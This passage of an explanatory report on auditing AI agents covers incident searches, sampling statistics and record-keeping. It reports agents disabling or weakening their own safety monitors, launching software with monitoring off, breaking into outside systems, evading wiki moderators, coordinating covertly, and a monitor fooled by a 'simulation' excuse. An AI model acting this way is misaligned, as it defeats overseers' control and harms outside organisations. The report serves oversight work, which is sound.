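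The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* says OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened parts of an internal monitoring system during coding tasks. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* adds that other agents had launched software with monitoring switched off. An auditor therefore can't assume that a monitor is still present because it was there when someone approved the agent. She can compare the number of sessions on the AI company's bill with the number of transcripts the monitor received, and investigate any gap. Where agents can edit code, a person should have to approve changes to the monitor or its alerts, and a separate program that the agents can't access should raise an alarm when the monitor's reports stop arriving.

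## Searching past records for incidents that were missed

Monitors mostly check for faults that their designers already know about. When a company learns of a new fault, it has to search old transcripts for earlier cases, including transcripts that passed a previous check and those nobody checked. Anthropic did this twice in 2026. OpenAI began a larger search after its agents attacked Hugging Face and was still working on it in the autumn.

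### How such a search works

Suppose a company discovers in June that a firewall mistake has let its coding agents reach the open internet since February. The auditor first decides which records to search, in this case every transcript since February from an agent that ran behind that firewall.

The auditor also has to decide what counts as an incident. In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published a voluntary guide for organisations that train or test advanced agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guide defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or human oversight set by the operator. A near-miss is an event that didn't become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The definition excludes actions an agent takes because of an attacker's hidden instructions, which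 the guide treats as instructed. An auditor using this definition would leave out a case where an agent sent the customer list to an attacker because of instructions hidden in a doctored invoice. An internal search should include such cases, because the company has lost the data regardless of who gave the instruction.

Next, the auditor checks that the records exist by comparing the archive with the AI company's bill. If 4,000 of March's 50,000 sessions are missing, she can't search them and has to say so when she presents her results.

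A simple program then searches the transcripts for text that nearly always appears when the fault occurs, such as the address of a public website, and discards the rest, which is most of them. The auditor should set this filter to flag too many transcripts rather than too few, because nobody will look again at what it discards, while a false alarm only adds one more transcript to read. An AI model reads the flagged transcripts, and people judge those it rates as serious.

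An incident has to get through every stage before anyone learns of it, so the search as a whole is less sensitive than any of its parts:

$$S = c \times s_1 \times s_2 \times s_3$$

Here $c$ is the share of all incidents whose records are in the search. The filter's sensitivity is $s_1$, the model's is $s_2$ and the human reviewers' is $s_3$, each measured on the incidents that reach that stage. If all four figures are 90%, the search finds only about 66% of all incidents.

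Finally, the auditor tests the search on cases she already knows about. She should insert their transcripts before the filter runs, so that the test covers the filter and every stage after it, and she shouldn't tell the reviewers which transcripts she inserted. This test can't measure $c$, because inserting a transcript guarantees that it is in the search.

### Anthropic's two searches

In its first search, Anthropic examined roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found the three incidents it disclosed on 30 July. The news site Lebanon24 gives the exact number of tests as 141,006 but reports six incidents, probably because it counted each run as an incident. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs, which Anthropic treats as one incident, and the other two incidents were single runs.

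To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic had used what it calls an agentic search, in which an AI agent looks for the relevant material. This search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic's staff noticed the gap in August, while assembling transcripts for an outside investigation by METR. When they scanned the missed transcripts, they found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems.

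The problem was $c$ in the formula above. The fourth incident's transcript wasn't among the records searched, so even a perfect reader would have missed it. The company learned of the gap only because its staff had to gather the same kind of records again for another purpose. In effect, they compared two lists, which an auditor can do deliberately to estimate how many agents are missing from a register.

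For the second search, Anthropic deliberately included far more transcripts than it expected to need, roughly 481 million. They came from all the work of its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and from training environments, the logs of subagents (agents that another agent starts to do part of a job) and many evaluations unrelated to security. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. At ten minutes per transcript, one person would have needed about 850 years of working time to read them.

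This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity, but there could have been any number of milder ones. The filter could also have excluded relevant transcripts. For example, if an agent deleted files on one of Anthropic's internal servers without going online, its transcript might have contained no public address, and Claude would then never have read it.

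A later discovery is another reason for caution. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, says that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to police in Philadelphia on 18 July and that this went undetected for 72 days, which would be until late September. The session may have been outside the 481 million transcripts, the search may have missed it, or Anthropic may consider it less severe than the four incidents. Any of these would be compatible with what Anthropic says it found.

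### What finding four out of four proves

A search that finds every known case sounds reliable, but four cases are very few. If a search finds each incident with probability $s$, and the four are independent tests, it finds all of them with probability $s^4$. The lowest sensitivity that this result leaves open at 95% confidence is therefore

$$s = 0.05^{1/4} \approx 0.47.$$

A search that misses more than half of all incidents would still find four out of four about once in every twenty tries.

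How much weight to give the absence of new cases depends on the search's sensitivity, which nobody has measured well. If the sensitivity was 47%, the search would have missed a single additional incident just as serious 53% of the time, both of two such incidents 28% of the time, and all of four 8% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, finding no new cases is therefore compatible with four other incidents just as serious. If the sensitivity was 90%, the search would have missed both of two incidents only 1% of the time.

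Even the 47% lower limit is too high, because the four cases are not independent. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, and in each a configuration mistake had left internet access open. A filter that catches one will probably catch the others, so catching all four may be little more evidence than catching one, which would rule out only sensitivities below 5%. The people who designed the search also knew all four cases and chose signs that appear in them.

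The known cases were probably also easy to find, because Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to conceal what it had done. An agent that falsified its record would be harder to find. Claude also read the records for the search, and one of Anthropic's monitors had already accepted Mythos 5's claim that its target was a simulation. The second search found that case, but Claude might have believed the same excuse in a less obvious transcript.

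Reading 9.2 million transcripts was a serious effort, and the search may well have found nearly every incident. To demonstrate a sensitivity of at least 90% at the same confidence, Anthropic would have to test the search on 29 varied cases and find them all. For 95% sensitivity, it would need 59. It doesn't have that many real incidents, so someone would have to write realistic fake ones, preferably someone who didn't help design the filter.

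### OpenAI's review

OpenAI is searching roughly 50 petabytes of logs from training and testing. According to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, OpenAI works backwards one month at a time. After a broad search, three rounds of AI review narrow down the results, and human investigators then look at each remaining case. The work uses about 7,000 specialised processors and costs more than half a million dollars a day.

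| | Anthropic's first search | Anthropic's second search | OpenAI's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | About 141,000 transcripts of security tests | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | About 50 petabytes of training and testing logs |
| Method | Search by an AI agent | Filter for internet access, then Claude | Broad search, three AI reviews, then people |
| Result | Three incidents; a fourth missed | The same four; no others as severe | Over 100 organisations notified by 26 September; unfinished |

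Incidents can occur during ordinary tasks. OpenAI had set its models to research how much governments spend per person on medicines for skin conditions. During this and other work in June, the models accessed the websites of four Australian government bodies in unauthorised ways. OpenAI discovered this through its review in mid-August. It says the agents didn't access any individual medical or crime records. It also says research agents tend to seek out authoritative public sources, which is partly why governments and universities are among the organisations affected. A filter that looked only for malicious software would probably miss such cases.

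OpenAI notifies an organisation when a model has bypassed the organisation's security controls without permission or affected the availability of its services. If OpenAI isn't sure, it leans towards sending the notice. A notice therefore doesn't prove that an agent broke into anything. The criteria also cover only effects on outsiders, so an agent that damaged OpenAI's own systems would not add to the number of notices.

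The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, published in November, says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint opens a lawsuit, and no court has yet tested its claims. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the number is higher than OpenAI has disclosed publicly and higher than outside researchers have found. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified.

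The two totals can't be compared directly because one counts organisations and the other counts episodes, and an episode may affect a dozen organisations or none. A reader also needs to know what OpenAI meant by losing control, and the Attorney General complains that the company refused to give detailed information about the full set of incidents. An auditor who publishes a total should say what it counts, how much of the archive she has searched, and which cases her definition leaves out.

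The totals will probably rise. After one month, OpenAI had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face attack, but it expected to find more cases, some of them months old. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the company expects the review to take months. Until the review is finished, a month with no known incidents may be one that OpenAI hasn't checked yet.

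### What outsiders found

Outside researchers have found some of OpenAI's incidents without access to its records. The best-known case involves DSEwiki, a German website where software developers once shared notes. It had received about 20 edits in ten years. In 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, AI agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts on it under more than 3,700 names.

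The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June. Fortune (2026) reports that one agent then posted a way around the deletions on a backup page where other agents could find it. In work led by the Nightingale Collective, four researchers used the wiki's saved edit history to rebuild the deleted pages, and published them in September. The day after publication, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour.

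Several clues pointed to OpenAI before it confirmed anything. Some of the agents used names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and about 98.5% of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from sources linked to OpenAI, which the researchers took as evidence that the company's staff had noticed the agents and shut them down. If they are right, OpenAI knew about the incident before the researchers did, although the researchers were the first to publish it.

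Each clue is weak alone. Anyone can choose a username, and many businesses rent computers from Azure. The visits and the sudden stop fit the researchers' explanation, but the timing doesn't show who gave an order or what they understood about the incident. Together, the clues gave the researchers good reason to ask OpenAI, and its acknowledgement then settled whose agents they were.

A second article by Fortune (2026) describes traces found soon afterward, including close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where agents left links to help each other with tasks. On simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages, many of them about a task involving cancer statistics for Iowa. At Vanderbilt University, agents requested a single news page tens of thousands of times. These requests put their queries about FBI crime data, along with one user's access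 key, in a log that anyone could read.

Researchers can find this kind of activity because the agents wrote something in a public place. An agent that only reads pages usually leaves its trace in the website owner's private log, and one that misbehaves inside its developer's network leaves no trace outside it. A TechRadar article estimates that about half of the roughly 30 cases disclosed by four AI companies between July and October reached an outside party. On that estimate, even someone who could see every affected website would miss the other half.

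Public traces also can't establish how many agents took part, since an agent may use several names or share one with other agents. They rarely identify the model. Most importantly, they don't include the agent's instructions, so an outsider often can't separate misaligned behaviour from misuse, because she can't tell whether the agent was exceeding its task, obeying a careless instruction or helping a person who meant harm.

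Companies' own disclosures don't always fill these gaps. Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI systems, has collected 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* says that public reports gave the exact model and version for only 12% of these incidents and fully disclosed the root cause for 24%.

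Incidents discovered by outsiders are still very useful to the company that holds the records, because they are known cases that didn't come from its own search. OpenAI could give its reviewers the relevant months of logs without mentioning the two wikis or Vanderbilt, and see whether the search finds the responsible agents. This would be a fairer test than Anthropic's four cases. It would also test whether the logs are complete, which inserted transcripts cannot do. If the search failed, OpenAI could check whether the transcript was missing or a reviewer overlooked it.

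### The records that a later search needs

A search for missed incidents can fail because nobody kept the right records. The fourth Anthropic incident took place in January and came to light in August. A company that deleted transcripts after 90 days would no longer have had the transcripts of it. According to TechRadar, Google took about four months to confirm a break-in by its Gemini model in May. In Manifold's collection of incidents, the median time from an agent's first harmful action to the company's disclosure was 70 days. Companies presumably discovered many of these incidents well before disclosing them, but the collection can't include incidents that nobody has found yet, and those may take the longest to find.

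Repairs can destroy evidence too. As part of its response to its agents' takeover of an internal service on 5 July, OpenAI later rebuilt Artifactory, the server that stores software packages. The agents had been using that server as a message board, and the rebuild erased the board, which OpenAI describes as a side effect. The agents' transcripts may still contain what they wrote, but investigators would have to reassemble the conversations from many separate records. Staff should copy a system before they clean it, even when the incident looks minor.

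According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the guide from NIST and its partners goes further and recommends preserving a model's weights and the environments in which it was trained, tested or used, as far as an investigation needs them. ("SI" is short for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.) A transcript shows only what an agent did once, so investigators have to run the same model in the same conditions to find out whether it would do the same again. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, on a workshop that NIST held in May, notes that incidents are hard to reproduce because AI systems may produce different outputs in similar conditions. Reproducing an incident is even harder without the original model and environment. A customer can't save the weights of a model that someone else runs,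 but it can at least record the exact version and keep its own instructions and tool settings.

The records must also connect each action to a particular agent. Suppose a database log shows that someone exported 40,000 customer addresses at 3:12 a.m. with a key that twenty agents share. The auditor would have to search all twenty agents' transcripts for the export, and if one transcript is missing, she may never be certain which agent was responsible. If each agent had its own credential, the log entry would identify the agent immediately. The system clocks must also agree, because an error of a few minutes can attach an action to the wrong session. According to Lebanon24, the guide calls for tamper-resistant logs, trusted timestamps and a record of actions that an agent attempted but the system refused. Refused actions can reveal what an agent was trying to do before it found a way that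 worked.

Before anything goes wrong, the company should list every environment in which its agents run, so that a later search can cover them all. Staff can check the list against bills for computing time, since a forgotten test environment still uses processors. The list should include environments at other organisations. Anthropic's four incidents occurred in exercises that a partner had built, and the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own testing of Mythos 5. An AI company that searches only its own servers may miss what happened on an evaluator's, so its contracts should require partners to keep transcripts and hand them over on request.

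A company can also make its records easier to search in advance. The guide suggests placing canaries, which are decoys that an agent should never touch, in environments. If a forbidden folder contains a file with a unique string, a simple program can later search millions of transcripts for that string. This will find agents that opened the file and recorded its contents, with almost no false alarms, but will miss those that went somewhere else.

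Detailed standards for this are still in preparation. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to study how logging should change for AI and could then update its general guidance on managing logs. The work would cover events in a model's lifecycle, the origin of data, and evidence for investigations.

### Storage cost and privacy

Storing transcripts usually costs less than the volume of data suggests. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing OpenAI's 50 petabytes would cost about $1 million a month, compared with more than $15 million to search them. Suppose each of the invented organisation's 10,000 agents runs 100 sessions a day and each transcript takes up one megabyte. A year of transcripts would then fill 365,000 gigabytes and cost about $7,300 a month to store. Many companies could afford that, though agents that handle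 images or video would need far more space.

Privacy is a stronger reason to delete records. A support agent's transcripts may contain customers' illnesses, debts and home addresses, and a coding agent's may contain passwords. The longer a company keeps these records, the more there is for a thief to steal or a curious employee to read. OpenAI is searching records from its research work rather than from ChatGPT, so it faces less of this problem than a hospital that wants to keep a year of its agents' conversations with patients.

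A reasonable compromise is for the company to store full transcripts for six months and a shorter log for two years. The log would record which agent ran, its configuration, the tools it used and the outside addresses it contacted. The company could remove passwords and names from the log, encrypt the full transcripts and require two people to approve any search of them. Whenever someone suspects an incident, the company should pause automatic deletion of all related records until the investigation ends.

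With only the shorter log, an auditor could still run a search like the first stage of Anthropic's and discover that an agent had contacted a stranger's server 18 months earlier. She could warn the server's owner, who may have his own logs. But she couldn't read what the agent had been told or how it had justified its actions, so she might never learn whether it had misbehaved or followed a bad instruction. A company should consider this loss when setting a six-month limit on full transcripts, and keep them longer for agents that can do the most damage.

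## How many agents or accounts must be checked

A thorough check of one agent may take an hour or more, so a company with 10,000 agents will usually check only some of them and draw conclusions about the rest. How many it must check depends mainly on how rare bad agents are and how often the check misses one.

### The chance of finding at least one

In the invented organisation, 10 of the 10,000 agents are wrongly deployed. Suppose its auditors choose 300 agents at random and check them without error. Each bad agent has a 97% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all ten are left out is about 0.97¹⁰, or 74%, so the auditors have about a 26% chance of finding at least one.

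In general, with $N$ agents of which $d$ are bad, a sample of $n$ and a check with sensitivity $s$, the chance of at least one finding is

$$P \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{s\,n}{N}\right)^{d}.$$

To find the sample that gives a 95% chance, the auditors set $P$ to 0.95 and solve for $n$:

$$n \approx \frac{N}{s}\left(1 - 0.05^{1/d}\right) = \frac{10{,}000 \times 0.259}{s}.$$

That is about 2,590 agents with a perfect check, and about 5,180 if the check detects only half of the bad agents it examines.

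| Agents checked | Chance of a finding, perfect check | Chance of a finding, check that misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 65% | 40% |
| 2,590 | 95% | 75% |
| 5,180 | 99.9% | 95% |

Finding every bad agent takes a much larger sample than finding one. A sample of 2,590 agents contains only two or three of the ten bad agents on average. For a 95% chance of including all ten, the auditors would have to check about 9,950 agents, which is nearly all of them. Veterinarians have the same problem when they try to show that a country's cattle are free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) notes that absolute proof would require testing every animal with a perfect test.

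Finding common faults takes far smaller samples. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes auditing whether staff understand the work AI did for them. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including a failure. The invented organisation would need about 3,690 checks for the same chance, because only one in 1,000 of its agents is bad.

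Random sampling can show whether a problem is widespread with relatively few checks, even at an AI company with a million operator accounts. If one account in 1,000 is bad, about 3,000 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one, only slightly more than 10,000 agents would require at the same rate. But sampling is a poor way to find a handful of bad accounts. If only ten of the million are bad, the same chance of finding one requires about 259,000 checks.

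### What a clean sample allows

The auditors who check 300 agents will most likely find nothing. To see what they can then claim, suppose the true share of bad agents is $p$. The chance of a clean sample is $(1-p)^n$. The largest share that is still compatible with a clean sample, at 95% confidence, makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

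Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean checks, it gives an upper limit of 1%, so the organisation could still have about 100 bad agents, ten times the real number. If the check misses half of the bad agents examined, the limit doubles to about 200.

Drug companies use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it also applies to subgroups. This matters when a few agents could do most of the damage. If only 30 of the 300 sampled agents can change salaries and all 30 pass, up to about 10% of all such agents could still be bad.

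Reviewers of AI transcripts can use the same arithmetic. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that ruling out a violation rate of 5% takes about 75 clean transcripts if human readers catch 80% of violations, and about 120 if an AI scanner catches half. Greater confidence requires more clean results. Ruling out a 1% rate at 99% confidence takes 459, according to *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), compared with about 300 at 95%.

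The $n$ in these formulas must be the number of independent random draws. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that AI developers had published. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic's counted different tasks with up to 30 attempts at each. Neither number can serve as a count of separate agents in the rule of three, and a "0%" with no count can't be used at all.

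The sample also describes only the list the auditors drew it from. *ASSERT* (2026), a paper on measurement in AI audits, points out that drawing more transcripts reduces uncertainty about the audited population but doesn't extend the result to another one. Auditors who sample from the register therefore learn nothing about unlisted agents, whose number they have to estimate separately.

### The cost of checking everyone

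A company could instead run a quick automatic check on all 10,000 agents. Suppose the check has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly deployed | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Acceptable | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

The check finds nine of the ten bad agents, but only 9 of its 109 flags, or about 8%, are right. With $p$ for the share of bad agents and $f$ for the false-positive rate, the share of correct flags is

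$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f(1-p)}.$$

Better sensitivity would barely help, because catching all ten bad agents would raise the share of correct flags only to 9%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or fewer than one acceptable agent wrongly flagged in every 1,000.

That is hard to achieve with a check that applies many criteria, because each one can raise a false alarm. *ASSERT* gives the combined false-positive rate as $1-(1-\alpha)^k$ for $k$ independent criteria that each have a false-positive rate of $\alpha$. With 20 criteria at 1% each, the combined rate is 18%, and the organisation would have about 1,800 false flags to investigate.

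For an AI company with a million accounts and the same share of bad ones, the original check would correctly flag 900 accounts and wrongly flag almost 10,000. The share of flags that are correct is still 8%, but automatically banning every flagged account would cut off nearly 10,000 honest customers.

False alarms also make it hard to show that a clean population is clean. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* calculates the effect for a tapeworm infection, using a test that wrongly flags 4% of healthy people. If officials want 99% confidence that the infection rate is below 1%, and they test 500 people in a region with no infection, they would declare the region free only 15% of the time. Testing 7,500 people would raise that to 93%.

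### A second, slower review

The usual remedy is to examine the flagged agents again, more carefully. Suppose the second review takes two hours per agent, confirms 90% of the bad agents it sees and wrongly confirms 5% of the acceptable ones. Reviewing the 109 flagged agents takes about 218 hours, compared with 20,000 hours to review every agent this way. About eight correct flags and five false ones remain, so 62% of the remaining flags are correct.

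On average, the two reviews together miss two of the ten bad agents. The first review passes one, which never reaches the second, and the second wrongly clears another. Reviewers should also sample the agents that the first review passed, as they should sample what an AI monitor passes.

The 62% figure holds only if the two reviews make different mistakes. Suppose half of the first check's false flags concern approved agents whose approval was never entered in the register. A second reviewer who consults the same register will confirm all 50 or so of these flags, and only about 13% of the confirmed cases will be right. If she asks the manager who gave each approval, she can clear most of these flags in minutes.

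Shared blind spots are just as harmful when a company runs two checks on every agent and investigates if either flags it. If each check independently misses 10% of bad agents, the two together miss only 1%. But if both miss the same agents, the company pays for the second check and still misses 10%. This could easily happen with two AI monitors that read the same transcript, since an excuse that stops one from flagging an agent, such as Mythos 5's claim that its target was simulated, may also stop the other.

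The second reviewer should therefore use different evidence and make her decision before she learns why the first check flagged the agent. The company can test this by planting known faults and counting how many both reviews miss. If each review misses 10% of the faults and their errors are independent, both should miss about one fault in 100. If both miss eight in 100, the second review adds very little.

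Meletis and colleagues report that disease programmes usually assume no false positives remain after follow-up, because investigators pursue each positive test until they confirm or refute it. Auditors can often do the same when an approval appears to be missing, because the approval either exists or doesn't. Misaligned behaviour will be harder to confirm or refute, because two careful readers may disagree about what the user wanted.

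### Agents that fail together

These sample sizes are valid only if each agent provides independent evidence. But agents that share a configuration tend to have the same faults. If ten branches of a company use one template for their booking agents, and the template mistakenly gives access to medical records, all ten agents have that access. An auditor who has checked one of them learns very little from the other nine.

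Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, $\rho$, which is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between groups. It is 0 if agents in a group are no more alike than agents chosen at random, and 1 if they all pass or all fail together. When auditors check $m$ agents in each group, they should divide the size of their sample by the design effect:

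$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Suppose the 300 agents in the sample consist of 30 groups of 10, and $\rho$ is 0.5. The design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$, so the 300 agents carry the information of about 55 independent ones. By the rule of three, a clean sample then allows a rate of about 5.5%, or 550 bad agents instead of 100. (The design effect properly describes the precision of an estimated share. For the chance of finding at least one bad agent it is an approximation, and usually a cautious one.)

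Even a small correlation matters when auditors check many members of each group. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the example of a survey that visits 75 households in each village to see whether they still use a donated stove. With $\rho$ at 0.2, the design effect is 15.8, so 7,200 households in 96 villages provide about as much information as 456 independent ones. If the villages differ in size, the design effect rises to 19.1. Group sizes also differ in companies where one configuration runs 400 agents and another runs two.

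The value of 0.5 for $\rho$ among agents is an assumption. Stevenson says that values above 0.4 are uncommon in animal disease, but copies of a program are probably more alike than cows in a herd. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports values from 0.30 to 0.77 for repeated runs of AI agents on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools. Each group in that study was a set of repeated attempts at one question, and the study measured correct answers instead of misbehaviour, so it shows only that high values are plausible. If $\rho$ were 0.05, the 300 agents would give as much information as about 207 independent ones, and if it were 0.9, about 33.

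Agents with different configurations can fail together too if they use the same model or communicate with each other, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face. Auditors who group agents only by configuration would then overestimate how much they have learned.

### Sampling by configuration or by instance

To find faults in the configuration, such as excessive permissions or an outdated model version, the auditor should check as many different configurations as she can and only one or two copies of each. If she checks one agent from each of 300 configurations, the design effect for shared configurations is 1, so the effective sample size is the full 300. To check whether agents have valid approval, she has to sample deployments, even when their settings are identical, because somebody may have copied an approved template for a purpose that nobody approved.

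To find faults in behaviour, an auditor needs records from many instances, because an agent may do harm in one session and work perfectly in the next. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports repeated runs of the same office tasks. On one task, involving a request for a change, the agent caused damage in 4 of 32 runs. If that is its true rate, an auditor who watched eight runs would see no damage about a third of the time. Several other tasks had no damage in eight runs, but that result is compatible with a true damage rate as high as 37%.

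Often the best plan is to choose configurations at random and then read several sessions from each. Mustahsan and colleagues show why the auditor should usually favour more groups over more repeats. If $n$ groups each supply $T$ runs, the variance of the estimated average is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between groups and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance within them. With 400 runs in total, the second term stays the same however she divides them, while the first shrinks as she adds groups. If the variance between groups is five times the variance within them, 100 groups with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 groups with 40 runs each.

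This plan gives a good estimate for the whole company but a poor one for any single configuration. If an agent could do great damage, for example because it pays suppliers, the auditor should also read hundreds of that agent's sessions, chosen from different customers and times of day.

### Checking high-risk agents more often

A simple random sample is as likely to include an agent that books meeting rooms as one that can empty a bank account. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) advises reviewers to oversample rare but critical categories. For example, if only 5% of conversations are about mental health crises, reviewers should read a larger share of those than of the others.

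Suppose 1,000 of the invented organisation's agents have high-risk access. The auditors check 200 of these and 100 of the remaining 9,000, again with a perfect check. If eight of the ten bad agents have high-risk access, the chance of finding at least one is 84%, compared with 26% for a simple random sample. If only one does, the chance is 28%, and if none do, it is 11%. The auditors therefore gain a great deal if they have correctly judged which agents are more likely to be bad. Even if bad agents are equally common everywhere, the auditors find the most dangerous ones more often.

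The drawback is that the sample no longer resembles the company. Suppose the auditors find two bad agents, both with high-risk access. Two out of 300 would suggest about 67 bad agents in the whole organisation. To correct this, they give each finding a weight equal to one divided by the agent's chance of selection, $\pi_i$:

$$\hat B = \sum_{\text{bad agents found}} \frac{1}{\pi_i} = \frac{1}{0.2} + \frac{1}{0.2} = 10.$$

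Each high-risk agent in the sample represents five agents, and each of the others represents 90. These weights make the estimate correct on average, but they can't make up for the small number of checks in the low-risk group. Finding one bad agent there would have added 90 to the estimate, and even after 100 clean checks, there could be as many as about 270 bad agents among the 9,000.

The estimate is valid only if every agent on the list had a known chance of selection above zero. If the auditors skip the low-risk agents, they cannot use weighting to estimate how many of those are bad, and staff may learn to describe their agents as low-risk. Auditors will also want to follow up tips and hunches, but nobody can calculate an agent's chance of being selected this way. They can check these agents first, count each bad one once, and draw the random sample from the rest. *Comprehension Audits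 to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* similarly gives auditors wide discretion but keeps a portion of audits random or stratified, so that the results can show trends.

### What "The Verification Tax" proves

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026), a preprint from April, argues that better models are harder to audit. The argument is about calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

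Wang proves that when an auditor estimates this error from $m$ answers that someone has marked right or wrong, the best possible method has a worst-case uncertainty of roughly

$$\left(\frac{L\,\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of wrong answers and $L$ limits how sharply the gap can change between similar levels of confidence. The upper and lower bounds in the proof still differ by a logarithmic factor. For a model that gets 16% of the 14,042 questions in the MMLU knowledge test wrong, with $L$ at 1.4, the formula gives about 2.5 percentage points. To halve that, the auditor would need eight times as many marked answers.

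As errors become rarer, the uncertainty shrinks more slowly than the error rate. To keep the uncertainty at, for example, a tenth of the error rate, an auditor needs four times as many marked answers each time the error rate halves. Wang also finds that with far fewer than about $1/\varepsilon$ marked answers, no method can detect a calibration error as large as the error rate. The auditor can reduce the uncertainty to about $\sqrt{\varepsilon/m}$ by choosing which confidence levels to test.

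Another of Wang's theorems covers methods that use no verified answers, such as asking a second model for its opinion. If $L$ is at least 1, their worst-case error is at least one half, however many questions they use. Wang also tested experimentally whether a model's confidence predicts the size of its calibration gap, but the paper gives two different figures for the share of comparisons that found no significant link, 80% in one place and 89% in another.

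The main result assumes that the marked answers are independent draws from one source, that the gap changes smoothly with confidence, and that most of the model's confidence scores are close to its actual accuracy. Correlated answers reduce the effective sample size, much as shared configurations do. Wang is the sole author, and other mathematicians should check the proofs before anyone bases a rule on them.

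Even if the proofs are right, the theorem on calibration does not transfer directly to finding unauthorised agents. An auditor looking for missing approvals has a finite list of agents and a yes-or-no question about each, with no confidence score to compare with the truth. At one bad agent in 1,000, the theorem's threshold of $1/\varepsilon$ comes to 1,000 checks. The ordinary sampling formula, without the theorem, shows that this many checks would give the invented organisation a 65% chance of finding a bad agent.

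Wang's theorem is more relevant to a monitor that gives each transcript a probability of misbehaviour. Suppose a company pauses every agent whose transcript scores above 90%, and wants to know whether nine in ten of those agents misbehaved. People have to judge a sample of transcripts to find out. Nearly all transcripts score close to zero, so they will learn more by choosing many with scores near 90% than by picking at random.

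## How often re-verification is needed

A sample describes the agents that existed on the day the auditors drew it. A month later, some owners will have left, some agents will have new tools, and many agents will be new. How soon auditors must repeat the audit depends on how fast such changes happen, how good each check is, and how long the organisation can tolerate a bad agent. Current rules settle very little of this.

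### What the rules require

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a catalogue of safeguards for US government systems that many companies also follow. It requires organisations to review accounts repeatedly but lets each one decide how often. The requirement covers accounts that belong to programs, so it applies to an agent with its own login. Organisations must also set a time limit for telling account managers that someone has left or that an account is no longer needed. Under an addition to the basic requirement, they also disable accounts that have expired, no longer belong to anyone, or have been idle too long.

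NIST plans versions of these controls for agents. On 20 October 2026, its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed single agents and groups of agents as proposed use cases.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) requires companies that handle payment cards to review all user accounts, including suppliers' accounts, at least once every six months, according to the wording reproduced at myctrl.tools. This became compulsory after 31 March 2025. For accounts that belong to programs, the wording in Cloudaware's *All access by application and system accounts and related access privileges* lets each company set the review frequency in its own risk analysis. The company must review that analysis at least every 12 months and whenever a change could affect the risk, according to the PCI Security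 Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4 Targeted Risk Analysis Guidance* (2024).

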